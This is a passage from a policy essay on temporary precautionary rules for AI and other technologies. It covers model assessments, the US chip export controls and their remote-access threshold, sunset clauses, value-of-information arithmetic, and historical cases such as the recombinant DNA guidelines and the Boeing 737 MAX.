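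An assessor that depends on the developer's goodwill for access, money or equipment has a reason to be lenient. In June Anthropic promised government testers its own technical staff and a large amount of computing power. This will probably improve the tests, but the government needs enough capacity of its own to continue if the company withdraws the offer.

The assessor named in the order should therefore be an outside body with a legal right to access the model and logs, paid from public funds whatever it finds. It should publish its conclusions in its own words. In the Fable 5 case, the public learned CAISI's opinion from one sentence in a company's announcement. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer be able to remove sensitive information from an evaluator's report but not unfavourable findings, and that the evaluator disclose when a removal affects the conclusions. The same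 rule should apply to removals by the government.

### Recording the costs of the rule

Officials usually estimate the costs of a restriction before they impose it, if they have time, but they can measure some of them only afterwards. Legion called the harm that the Fable 5 shutdown did to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", partly because its Canadian developers lost the model they were building with. Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, thought disruption had been minimal because Fable 5 had been available for only a few days. Both could be right, since a few companies can suffer badly even when the average loss is small. But Legion was seeking an injunction, and nobody appears to have checked its figures.

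The order also created work for customers that would not appear in Anthropic's sales figures. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool that might send requests to the two models, check whether foreign employees could reach them, and record when access stopped. Some effects will outlast the order. HSF Kramer noted that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the restriction so that it could collect users' nationality.

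Lost revenue is a poor measure of the rule's total cost. If customers stop spending $50m a month on a restricted model but spend $35m of it on the same company's older one, the company loses $15m a month in revenue. Customers may lose more than that if the older model is much worse at their work, or almost nothing if they barely notice the difference. An assessor can find out by asking a sample of customers what they used instead and how much longer their work took.

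The Italian order gave researchers an unusually good opportunity to measure such effects, because ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy but not in neighbouring countries. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first compared about 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They found that Italians' output fell by around half for two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools to get around the block. In a later study of more than 36,000 users, they found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. A ministry that relied on the first two days would have badly overestimated how much output a longer ban would reduce.

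Officials should record evasion and cost every week and use both figures to revisit the original decision. In the ministry's example, if the restriction turns out to cost $100m a month instead of $60m, the break-even probability rises from 3% to 5%. A ministry that puts the chance of danger at 4% should then lift the restriction, even though it has learned nothing new about the model.

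## Keeping, changing or ending the rule

When the assessment period ends, officials can make the rule permanent, amend it, renew it or end it. Evidence that justified starting a restriction may not justify continuing it. Suppose the ministry in the earlier example puts the chance of danger at 2% and bans the publication of a model's weights for two months because it expects to learn more. If the assessment then fails and the estimate is still 2%, ten more months of the ban would cost $600m and prevent an expected $400m of harm. The ministry was right to impose the ban but should now lift it unless it expects better evidence.

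| Decision | What the record should show |
|---|---|
| Make the rule permanent | The evidence of danger, what the rule has cost so far, answers to the main objections, and why the rule is worthwhile even if officials learn nothing more |
| Amend it | The finding behind each change, and which other parts officials reviewed and decided to leave alone |
| Renew it | Which tests are unfinished and why, and what result could still change the decision |
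| End it | Why the rule is no longer worthwhile, the date on which companies' duties stop, and which rules apply afterwards |

The US controls on AI chips are the best example of these decisions, because BIS has been revising them for four years. It has amended them many times and ended one large part, but was still issuing interim final rules in November 2026.

### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

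BIS released the first of these rules on 7 October 2022. It restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and took effect in stages over the next two weeks. BIS justified the rule mainly by citing the military uses of advanced computing, such as designing weapons on supercomputers. Export controls are exempt from ordinary rulemaking, so BIS did not have to propose the rule first. It published no estimate of how much the rule would slow Chinese AI or how many sales American companies would lose.

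Companies asked for clearer definitions and warned that controls imposed by the United States alone would send customers to foreign competitors. BIS responded by issuing two more interim final rules in October 2023. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the controls on chips and supercomputers, and *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) covered chipmaking equipment. BIS relaxed some details. For example, the 2022 rule had limited the help Americans could give to advanced chipmaking in China, and BIS now exempted individuals working for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries.

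The more important change was to the definition of a restricted chip. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that had both high computing power and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but almost the same computing power. BIS therefore dropped connection speed from the definition in 2023. Officials could not easily have learned of this weakness from a study before they adopted the rule, because it depended on how a company would redesign its products.

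Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) reported that BIS had kept the licensing requirements for all of China and would probably update the rules at least once a year. BIS revised and clarified both 2023 rules in another interim final rule in spring 2024. It issued two more interim rules that winter, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) in December and *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which covers checks by chip factories, in January.

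BIS responded to comments and events, but usually with another interim rule. This let it correct mistakes quickly. It also meant that BIS never had to publish an assessment of whether the controls as a whole were working. Companies had little certainty, because any part of the controls might change within a year. In April 2026, for instance, BIS (2026) moved the deadline for chip designers to apply for approval under the January 2025 rule to the end of the year.

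A final rule does not necessarily come from a better process. BIS issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) as a final rule without first proposing it. The rule let officials consider licences for China case by case for chips below a certain performance level, including Nvidia's H200. Among other conditions, BIS capped total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of that product's US sales.

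### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025), the rule sorted countries into three tiers. Nineteen low-risk countries could buy advanced chips with few restrictions, 25 embargoed ones could buy almost none, and the rest could buy up to a limit. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also restricted exports of the unpublished weights of certain advanced models.

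Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and until January 2026 for some provisions. Comments were due the same day in May, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The four-month comment period was generous, but companies had to prepare for the rule before BIS could answer their objections.

US allies and AI companies objected strongly to the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), they mainly feared that it would weaken competitiveness and innovation. But some AI companies supported the rule, and Anthropic wanted BIS to make one part stricter by lowering the number of chips that customers in the middle tier could buy without a licence, because smugglers could exploit the allowance. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it also had an interest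 in a stricter limit.

On 13 May, two days before comments closed, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that BIS cited the burden on industry, lost innovation and diplomatic trouble with the countries in the second tier. Critics had given similar reasons, but the new administration acted because it disliked the policy, before BIS could have considered all the comments.

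The rule then remained in effect for another 18 months. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the announcement's effect. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the process of rescinding the rule, and GAO found no sign that Commerce had taken any of the necessary steps. The rule was still legally in effect in May 2026, a year after the announcement.

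Commerce argued that its decision not to enforce the rule was a matter of internal discretion. GAO disagreed because the decision applied to every company, took effect immediately and was not a draft or a proposal. GAO concluded that the non-enforcement policy was a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. An agency that stops enforcing a restriction may therefore have to notify Congress formally, even if it leaves the text unchanged.

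Ending the rule only partway caused practical problems. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. A company that ignored the rule was relying on a press release, and a later administration might have taken a different view of shipments made while the rule was technically in force.

The Diffusion Rule had also moved a 2023 licence requirement, which applied to Chinese-owned companies even outside China, to another part of the regulations. After BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, companies asked whether the older requirement still applied, as Holland & Knight (2026) reports. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). A company that misread the announcement of the enforcement pause might have broken the law for a year.

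BIS finally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, as part of its rule on remote access. It removed the country tiers and the control on model weights, but kept the worldwide reach of controls on foreign-made chips and an exception for chip manufacturing. BIS could have avoided most of the confusion by publishing a one-page rule in May 2025 that stated which parts it was removing and which older requirements survived.

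BIS handled another interim rule more clearly. In September 2025 it extended restrictions on listed foreign companies to their affiliates. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) urged BIS to avoid unilateral controls that disadvantage US industry. Two weeks later, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) paused the rule until 9 November 2026. The pause was part of a trade truce with China, so the comments probably had little effect on it. But because BIS announced the pause in an official rule, companies knew that their duties had stopped and for how long.

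### The remote-access rule

Chinese companies that were not allowed to buy advanced chips could still rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced chips as BIS tightened its controls on China. The interim final rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026 is meant to stop these rentals.

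The published reasoning mostly concerns closing the gap between renting and buying. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it wanted to stop companies circumventing existing restrictions. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that BIS expects about 100 more licence applications a year. That is a useful estimate of paperwork, but not of how much business data centres will lose or how much the rule will slow Chinese developers.

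ChinaTalk, which supports the rule, has tried to estimate its benefit. It calculates that remote access provides about a fifth of China's AI computing power. In April, using an earlier model, it estimated more than a third. The estimate changed too much in seven months to settle exactly how strict the rule should be, but either figure suggests that remote access is important.

The comment period had not closed by early December, so BIS had no full set of comments to answer. Law firms had already identified some likely objections:

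- WilmerHale calls the threshold for needing a licence "notably low". It also points out that BIS requires data centres to get a licence for "significant" computing power without specifically defining the word.
- Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that chip designers based in some friendly countries, including Israel, will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.
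- Morrison Foerster considers some of what BIS now says about past deals contestable.

The last objection concerns the 2023 rule, which required a licence to export certain chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says the rule always covered chips in a foreign data centre if a Chinese company had remote use of more than half of the computing power. It has invited companies that broke the rule on this reading to report themselves. Many companies had relied on BIS's earlier advice and thought renting was legal.

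BIS may be right about the words "for an entity", but it should have clarified them much earlier, for example when it revised the 2023 rule in 2024, before companies built more data centres on the opposite assumption. Clarifying a provisional rule becomes more disruptive as more people rely on their own reading of it.

Comments are due by 19 January 2027, but existing data centres above the threshold must obtain their licences by 17 February, 90 days after 19 November. That leaves BIS about four weeks to answer the comments before the licence deadline. A company that waits for those answers before applying will probably be too late, and one that applies early still needs BIS to decide in time. If BIS can't answer the main comments by mid-February, it should extend the deadline for companies that have applied.

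### What the threshold allows

BIS calculates a chip's *total processing performance* (TPP) by multiplying the trillions of operations it can perform each second by the bit length of the numbers it uses. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. Exporters need a licence if they know a data centre will give covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total.

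| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The figures in the table come from National Law Review. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that TechCrunch calculated a figure of about 750 H100s. With servers and cooling, that many H100s would use roughly one megawatt. In May 2025 BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26,900,000 TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, a year without a licence.

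BIS has not published a calculation showing why 12,000,000 is the right number. One way to check it is to estimate what a developer could train just below that threshold. If the chips achieve 40% of their maximum speed on 16-bit numbers, they perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the usual US threshold for a frontier model. By this measure, BIS could raise its threshold several times over and still stop a company from training such a model in one data centre within a year.

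But a developer can train a strong model with less. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million H800 chip-hours for the final training of its V3 model in 2024. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so 758 of them, which total just under 12,000,000 TPP, could repeat that training in about five months. DeepSeek-V3 was among the best open-weight models of its time. If BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from renting enough computing power to train such a model, even a limit of 12,000,000 TPP may be too high.

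The right threshold therefore depends on what BIS is trying to prevent, and BIS should state that goal before it asks whether the number is correct. Several kinds of evidence could then justify raising or lowering the threshold.

*Licence decisions.* Suppose 40 of the 100 applications in the first year are for between 12,000,000 and 26,900,000 TPP. If BIS approves 38 of them without conditions, it could raise the threshold to 26,900,000, and only two deals it might have stopped would escape review. If it refuses 20, it has good reason to keep the lower threshold. These counts could mislead BIS, because companies that expect a refusal may not apply. ChinaTalk notes that BIS has not stated what factors it will consider, so outsiders could not tell whether a refusal reflected the risk or a change in trade policy.

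Companies could stay just below the limit of 12,000,000 TPP because it applies separately to each data centre or group of linked data centres. A Chinese developer could rent 11,000,000 TPP from each of ten unconnected sites. It would struggle to train one large model across them, but it could run experiments or serve customers. If many data centres offer slightly less than the limit, BIS might do better to cap the total that one customer can rent than to lower the limit for every site.

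If developers need less computing power to build equally good models, BIS has a reason to lower the threshold. But if leading developers come to use far larger clusters, 12,000,000 TPP becomes a smaller share of the computing power needed to compete with them.

*Other routes to chips.* *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, about 1,500 times the power of a cluster at the threshold. If the estimate is even roughly right, BIS would gain more by stopping smuggling than by lowering the threshold from 750 chips to 400. The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, where a Chinese company can still rent chips.

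BIS can collect most of this evidence from licence applications and the reports it already requires. It should publish the totals in bands, without naming companies, so that commenters can argue about the number using the same facts as officials.

### How often agencies follow up

BIS at least answered many of the comments on its 2022 rule. Other US agencies often ask for comments after adopting a rule and never respond. GAO's *Agencies Could Take Additional Steps to Respond to Public Comments* (2012) found that agencies published about 35% of major rules (those with the largest economic effects) from 2003 to 2010 without first publishing a proposal.

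GAO looked closely at 123 of these major rules. Agencies had asked for comments on 77 of them, but for 26 of those they neither issued a follow-up rule nor responded to the comments. Agencies therefore both requested comments and responded to them for at most 51 of the 123 rules, or 41%. GAO also found that when agencies did respond, they often changed the rule to improve it, so some avoidable mistakes probably stayed in force where agencies didn't respond.

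The figures are old, and agencies may have followed up on some of the later rules after GAO finished its count. The figures are also a poor guide to the quality of a response, since an agency can answer every comment without changing the rule. Still, a company subject to an interim rule with a request for comments should not assume that the agency will revisit it.

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, had recommended in 1995 that agencies invite comments after adopting a rule whenever they skip them because of urgency, and then publish responses to significant objections, along with any changes. In return, it encouraged courts not to overturn the revised rule merely because the agency had lacked a good reason to skip comments at the start. GAO suggested that the White House budget office issue guidance on responding to comments,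 but the office did not think this was necessary.

### Whether later comments can replace earlier ones

Courts have disagreed about whether comments taken after a rule is adopted can make up for the lack of comments before. In *Sharon Steel v. EPA* (1979), a federal appeals court held that they could not. It worried that a company would have to come "hat-in-hand" to officials who had already made up their minds. If later comments were always enough, agencies could also skip the required proposal whenever they liked.

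Other courts have been more flexible. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has asked whether the agency kept an open mind when it considered the later comments. In *United States v. Johnson* (2011), another appeals court found that the government had lacked good cause to skip public comment on a rule about registering sex offenders, but upheld the defendant's conviction because the mistake had not harmed him.

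The Supreme Court rejected the open-mind test in *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020). In 2017, three departments had issued interim final rules that let more employers refuse to cover contraception in their health plans. The departments asked for comments and adopted very similar final rules in 2018. Pennsylvania and New Jersey argued that the final rules were invalid because the departments had never published a proposal and had not seriously reconsidered their position.

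The Court held that the interim rules contained everything a proposal needs, including the substance of the rule and its legal basis, so it did not matter that the departments gave them a different title. The departments had also taken comments, explained the final rules and published them at least 30 days before they took effect. The Court found that the law did not require judges to ask whether the departments had also been open-minded.

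Under the decision, an agency can protect its final rule by taking comments before adopting it. The Court did not decide whether the departments had good cause to put the interim rules into force without comments, so a company may still be able to challenge an interim rule for the period before the final rule. An agency that never finishes the process gets no protection from the decision.

I think this is a sensible result for urgent rules on AI, because it rewards agencies for finishing the work. The worry in *Sharon Steel* is still reasonable, since officials do not like to admit that a rule they have been enforcing was a mistake. But a judge can more easily check whether an agency answered a specific objection than whether its officials were willing to change their minds.

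None of this gives BIS much reason to finalise its chip rules, because a court would not set an export rule aside for lack of comments. BIS asks for comments on its interim rules by choice, and only Congress or the White House can make it respond.

### Do temporary rules become permanent?

Critics of temporary rules argue that companies and agencies adapt to them until nobody wants to remove them. A company that has paid to comply may prefer to keep a rule that will be expensive for new competitors. Officials hire staff and build procedures around the rule, and other rules begin to refer to it.

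The chip controls fit this account fairly well. The 2022 restrictions have lasted through two changes in the definition of a restricted chip and a change of president. Companies adapted mainly by looking for ways around the rules, and BIS then extended the rules to cover what they had done. It changed the definition to include chips with slower connections and added a licence requirement for remote access. Even when BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule, it kept parts that companies and other controls had come to depend on.

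The Diffusion Rule is the main exception. BIS stopped enforcing it two days before most companies had to comply, so they had not yet rebuilt their businesses around it. This fits the idea that rules last because companies adapt to them, but the new administration's hostility to the rule is a simpler explanation. One case is not enough to conclude that delaying compliance makes a rule easier to remove.

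The usual remedy is an end date. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argues that an end date makes a law easier to pass but harder to keep. Opponents resist less at first because they will get another chance to defeat it, while supporters must win a second time. Gersen considers end dates particularly useful for newly recognised risks, because legislators can act on limited information and decide again when they know more.

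Some evidence supports his point about passing laws. In *Sunsets and Federal Lawmaking* (2015), Frank Fagan and Fırat Bilgel studied bills from the 2007–2008 US Congress and found that an end date made a bill more likely to become law. But if end dates make AI restrictions easier to adopt, governments may adopt more weak ones, and the total burden could rise even if each restriction lasts for less time.

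End dates do not reliably produce a serious review. After the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974, the British Parliament passed emergency powers against terrorism that were due to expire in six months. It renewed or replaced them for more than 25 years, until it passed a permanent law. The US Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Each end date prompted companies to lobby for an extension more than it prompted Congress to test whether the credit was worthwhile.

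In other cases, an end date has forced a real decision. The government's power to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk relied on a section of the Patriot Act that was due to expire in June 2015. Congress let the section lapse briefly, then restored it in a narrower form that ended bulk collection. Edward Snowden's leaks two years earlier had provided new evidence and created public pressure, and the deadline meant that supporters of the programme could not keep it by avoiding a vote.

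US states provide a larger sample. From 1976, about three dozen states passed laws that would abolish public agencies on a set date unless the legislature renewed them. A 1982 survey by the campaign group Common Cause found that states had ended roughly one in five of the agencies they reviewed and changed many others. Richard Kearney found in *Sunset* (1990) that the abolished agencies were mostly small. He also found that about a dozen states had since repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took so much time. One in five is a meaningful rate, but small agencies have few defenders, so the rate for an important national-security rule would probably be much lower.

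I find the claim that temporary rules last more convincing than the claim that end dates force useful review. An end date means that somebody must act to keep the rule, but they may have no new evidence, and without it they will probably repeat the arguments they used the first time. An end date is therefore most useful when the government has also paid for a study that will finish shortly before it.

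Ending the whole remote-access rule automatically would be risky, because Chinese companies could train models during even a short lapse and BIS could not undo that training afterwards. A milder penalty for delay would keep the rule but raise its threshold. If BIS had not both answered the comments and published its licensing figures by November 2027, the threshold could rise to the Diffusion Rule's 26,900,000 TPP until it had.

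Even such a deadline could backfire if the officials responsible for the analysis dislike the rule, because they could weaken the rule by doing nothing. BIS issued the remote-access rule at the direction of others, so this is plausible. Whoever sets the deadline should assign the analysis to a body that does not benefit from missing it.

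## Judging whether the assessment was informative or too late

A government can finish the analysis it promised and still learn nothing it can use. Officials may get the result after their last chance to act on it, or they may have commissioned tests that could only have supported what they had already decided. Outsiders can judge an assessment by asking three questions:

1. *Relevance.* Could a plausible result have changed the decision?
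2. *Timing.* Did the result arrive while the decision was still open?
3. *Duty.* Did someone have to act on it?

An assessment can be relevant even if it doesn't change the decision. If evaluators find that a restricted model is dangerous, officials will keep the restriction, but the tests were still worth running if officials would have lifted it after a clean result. The best evidence of relevance is a passing score that officials wrote down before the tests.

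Timing can be hard to judge because a decision about a rule is sometimes made before the rule ends. For example, BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule two days before comments were due, so a company that used the full comment period was too late to influence that decision.

A duty to act requires a named person to lift the rule, change it or explain in writing why it should stay the same, all by a set date. It does not require officials to accept every finding. The first Fable 5 letter created no such duty, so officials did not have to respond to the evidence that weaker models could do the same work.

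### What a late result is worth

Economists define the *value of information* as the expected gain from deciding after an assessment rather than without it. It is zero if no result could change the decision.

Suppose the ministry in the earlier example restricts its model for twelve months. As before, the model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, a dangerous model would cause $2bn of harm a month, and the restriction costs $60m a month. Since 5% is above the 3% break-even probability, a ministry that learned nothing would keep the rule all year, at a cost of $720m.

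If a perfect assessment arrives after two months, the ministry has spent $120m and spends another $600m only if the model is dangerous. The expected cost is $120m + 5% × $600m = $150m, so the assessment is worth $570m. In general:

*value of a perfect assessment = (1 − p) × monthly cost of the restriction × months left*

Here that comes to $57m for each month left.

| Month in which the result arrives | Months left | Value |
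|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | $570m |
| 4 | 8 | $456m |
| 8 | 4 | $228m |
| 12 | 0 | Nothing |

A late test may still be worth finishing, because testing usually costs much less than the restriction. If the remaining work costs $5m and officials can act on the result at once, finishing the test pays for itself even with only three days left.

In this example, the assessment is valuable only if it finds that the model is safe, because the ministry is already restricting it. If the chance of danger were 2%, the ministry would leave the model on the market, and the valuable result would be finding that it is dangerous. A perfect assessment in month 2 would then be worth $388m, since it would stop ten months of harm from a dangerous model. Delay therefore reduces the value of an assessment whether the government restricts the model or leaves it on the market in the meantime.

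These figures also hold only if the ministry acts on what it learns. If there is only a 50% chance that it will, the assessment in month 2 is worth $285m instead of $570m. A binding duty to act could therefore be worth as much as finishing the assessment five months earlier.

### What a mistaken result is worth

Real tests miss some dangerous models and flag some safe ones. A test's *sensitivity* is the share of dangerous models it catches, and its *specificity* is the share of safe models it clears. Suppose that of 1,000 models like the ministry's, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe.

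| | 80% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 60% sensitivity, 60% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models the test clears | 10 | 20 |
| Safe models the test clears | 855 | 570 |
| Chance of danger after a clearance | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| Chance of danger after an alarm | 30% | 7.3% |
| What the ministry should do | Lift the rule after a clearance, keep it after an alarm | Keep the rule either way |

The better test is useful because a clearance lowers the chance of danger to below 3%. The weaker test is worthless, even if it is free and immediate, because the ministry should keep the rule whatever the result. If the ministry mistakenly lifted the rule after the weaker test gave a clearance in month 2, it would be $46m worse off on average than if it had never run the test.

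Before paying for a test, officials can check whether a clearance could change their decision by dividing the share of dangerous models the test clears by the share of safe models it clears. In this example, a clearance can change the decision only if the result is below about 0.59, which is the odds of danger at the 3% break-even point divided by the odds at 5%. The better test scores 20/90, or 0.22, and the weaker one scores 40/60, or 0.67. If evaluators raised the weaker test's sensitivity from 60% to 70%, its score would fall to 0.5, and in month 2 it would be worth about $51m.

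Speed can matter more than accuracy. The test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity is worth about $319m in month 2, compared with $228m for a perfect assessment in month 8. The perfect assessment is better only if it arrives within about six and a half months. These figures assume that nobody notices a missed danger until the end of the year, when the harm stops. If a missed danger could do permanent damage, the ministry should be willing to wait longer for accuracy.

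Nobody knows the error rates of most tests for dangerous capabilities, which is the hardest part in practice. A ministry can still ask evaluators whether they would expect their test to catch a dangerous model. If it would not surprise them to see a dangerous model pass, a clean result should not end the restriction.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, for example by putting a toad's genes into a bacterium. Some of them feared that an altered bacterium might escape and cause disease. In 1974 a committee of leading researchers asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to agree on precautions.

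The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the work, turned these precautions into guidelines. It announced them on 23 June 1976 and put them into effect the same day (National Institutes of Health, 1976). These prohibited some experiments and required laboratories to contain others. According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), the guidelines bound only NIH-supported research, but other federal agencies and most companies also adopted them.

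A 1969 law required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. National Institutes of Health officials admitted in the *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) that they had acted before completing this process. They argued that waiting would have made a dangerous organism more likely to escape. The National Library of Medicine records that William Howard Taft IV, the health department's general counsel, drafted the legal opinion that let them go ahead.

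Donald Fredrickson, then NIH's director, had other reasons to hurry. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he recalls that scientists were losing patience with the voluntary agreement and that critics were threatening to seek local bans. NIH published the draft statement in September 1976 and the final one in October 1977, 16 months after the guidelines.

The statement was unlikely to change the decision to have guidelines. In the draft, NIH considered alternatives such as doing nothing, refusing to fund the research and reviewing each project separately. But it had little experimental evidence, and it conceded that its confidence in the guidelines rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists". Scientists had largely written the guidelines, so relying on their judgment again was a weak check.

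The final statement came too late for the guidelines, but it helped to protect an experiment that would test whether they needed to be so strict. Two NIH scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, planned the experiment to measure the danger directly, and in May 1977 opponents sued to block it. The government used the statement in its defence. In March 1978 the court refused to stop the experiment, finding that NIH had taken "a hard look" at the consequences.

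More useful evidence came from specialists in infectious disease. Fredrickson regretted that they had played so little part in writing the guidelines, because they better understood how unlikely *E. coli* K-12 was to cause an epidemic. About 80% of recombinant DNA studies used this laboratory strain. In June 1977 a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, brought together old and new evidence about the bacteria that researchers used.

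This evidence was relevant and the rules could still be changed, but nobody was required to change them by a particular date. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* explains that NIH chose guidelines over regulations partly because guidelines would be easier to revise. But NIH forgot to include a procedure for revising them. Fredrickson thought they clearly needed revision within six months, yet they stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. The revised version took effect on 2 January 1979, about 18 months after the workshop.

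Under the new version, anyone could propose a change. The proposal had to appear in the government's official journal at least 30 days before the advisory committee discussed it in public, and the director then decided. After making no general revisions in the first 30 months, NIH made three in the next 30. It relaxed containment for many K-12 experiments in January 1980, extended the changes in November 1980, and exempted research with K-12 in July 1981.

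LeRoy Walters, who served on the advisory committee, argues in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the main problem may have been the missing procedure rather than the strictness of the first rules. He estimates that the episode delayed research by two or three years at most. Fredrickson adds in the preface that the early restrictions "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks", because scientists could not easily run the experiments needed to measure them.

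Rowe and Martin's team published their results in 1979, too late for the first revision but in time for the others. They had put the DNA of a mouse virus into K-12 bacteria and found that the bacteria were much less infectious than the virus. The historian Susan Wright doubts that the study was a fair test. According to Grist, transcripts of the planning meetings show that scientists avoided known pathogens partly for political reasons, and one scientist called it "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Wright also points out that some test animals developed tumours.

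Most laboratories used K-12, so testing it was a reasonable way to decide how strictly to regulate it, but the experiment was much weaker evidence about pathogens. It was less relevant than it looked if the planners chose K-12 because they expected a reassuring answer. Grist's article also claims that the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal, but the team published its tumour tests on hamsters in *Science* in 1979.

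NIH later made a similar mistake with a different rule. The 1976 guidelines prohibited the deliberate release of altered organisms, but a 1978 amendment let NIH approve exceptions. A federal court ruled in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1984) that NIH had not carried out the required environmental review of the amendment. The 1977 environmental impact statement could not substitute for that review, because NIH had written it about rules that kept the organisms in the laboratory. An appeals court narrowed the order the next year but still blocked the field test in dispute.

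### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Flight-control software known as MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not ground the 737 MAX, but on 7 November it issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond if this happened again.

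FAA analysts finished a risk assessment on 3 December 2018, according to FlightGlobal. They forecast as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing left the fault uncorrected. On 10 March 2019, 97 days later, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, bringing total deaths to 346. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the crash.

The assessment came early enough to act on, since the FAA could have grounded the aircraft on any of those 97 days. But the alarming forecast was less informative for that decision than it sounds. According to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019), the analysts assumed that nobody would repair the software, although Boeing was already working on a repair. They also forecast crashes over about 45 years in an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft, according to Good Morning America. The FAA needed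 to know the risk over the next few months, when far fewer would be flying.

That risk might have looked different. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flies for 25 years, the fleet flies 120,000 aircraft-years, so 15 crashes means one per 8,000 aircraft-years. About 350 aircraft were in service that winter, and they would have flown about 93 aircraft-years in 97 days. By this rough calculation, the chance of another crash in that time was only a little over 1%.

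This makes the FAA's decision easier to understand, but it depends on an optimistic assumption about pilots. The FAA concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow the directive and react within ten seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). If the true figure were 90, and every crew that failed to react in time crashed, there would be ten times as many crashes. The forecast would rise from 15 crashes to 150, and the chance of one within 97 days would rise to about 11%.

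The FAA already had some reason to suspect that the forecast was too low, because the first crash came after the whole fleet had flown at most a few hundred aircraft-years, far fewer than 8,000. One crash is weak evidence about a crash rate, but it should have led the FAA to test the assumption about pilots. The FAA could have done this in days by running simulator trials with ordinary airline crews.

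Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the second crash, defended the earlier decision at a House hearing in December 2019. He said the agency had believed the emergency directive was sufficient, as Aerospace America reports. The assessment should have tested that belief. The public first saw the analysis at the same hearing, a year after the FAA completed it.

The FAA's leaders apparently did not have to explain at the time why a forecast of 15 crashes did not justify stronger action. The House Transportation Committee later had to investigate who had known about it. A duty to answer the forecast in writing would have made someone defend the figure of 99 crews out of 100, though it would not have guaranteed a grounding.

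### The EU's missing and late assessments

The European Commission published an impact assessment with its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. The assessment could not show what the Act's rules for general-purpose models would cost or achieve, because those rules were written later. The proposal contained no separate rules for such models. Member states' ministers drafted some during 2022, and the European Parliament added its own in 2023, after ChatGPT had drawn attention to the models. The two sides negotiated the final rules later that year.

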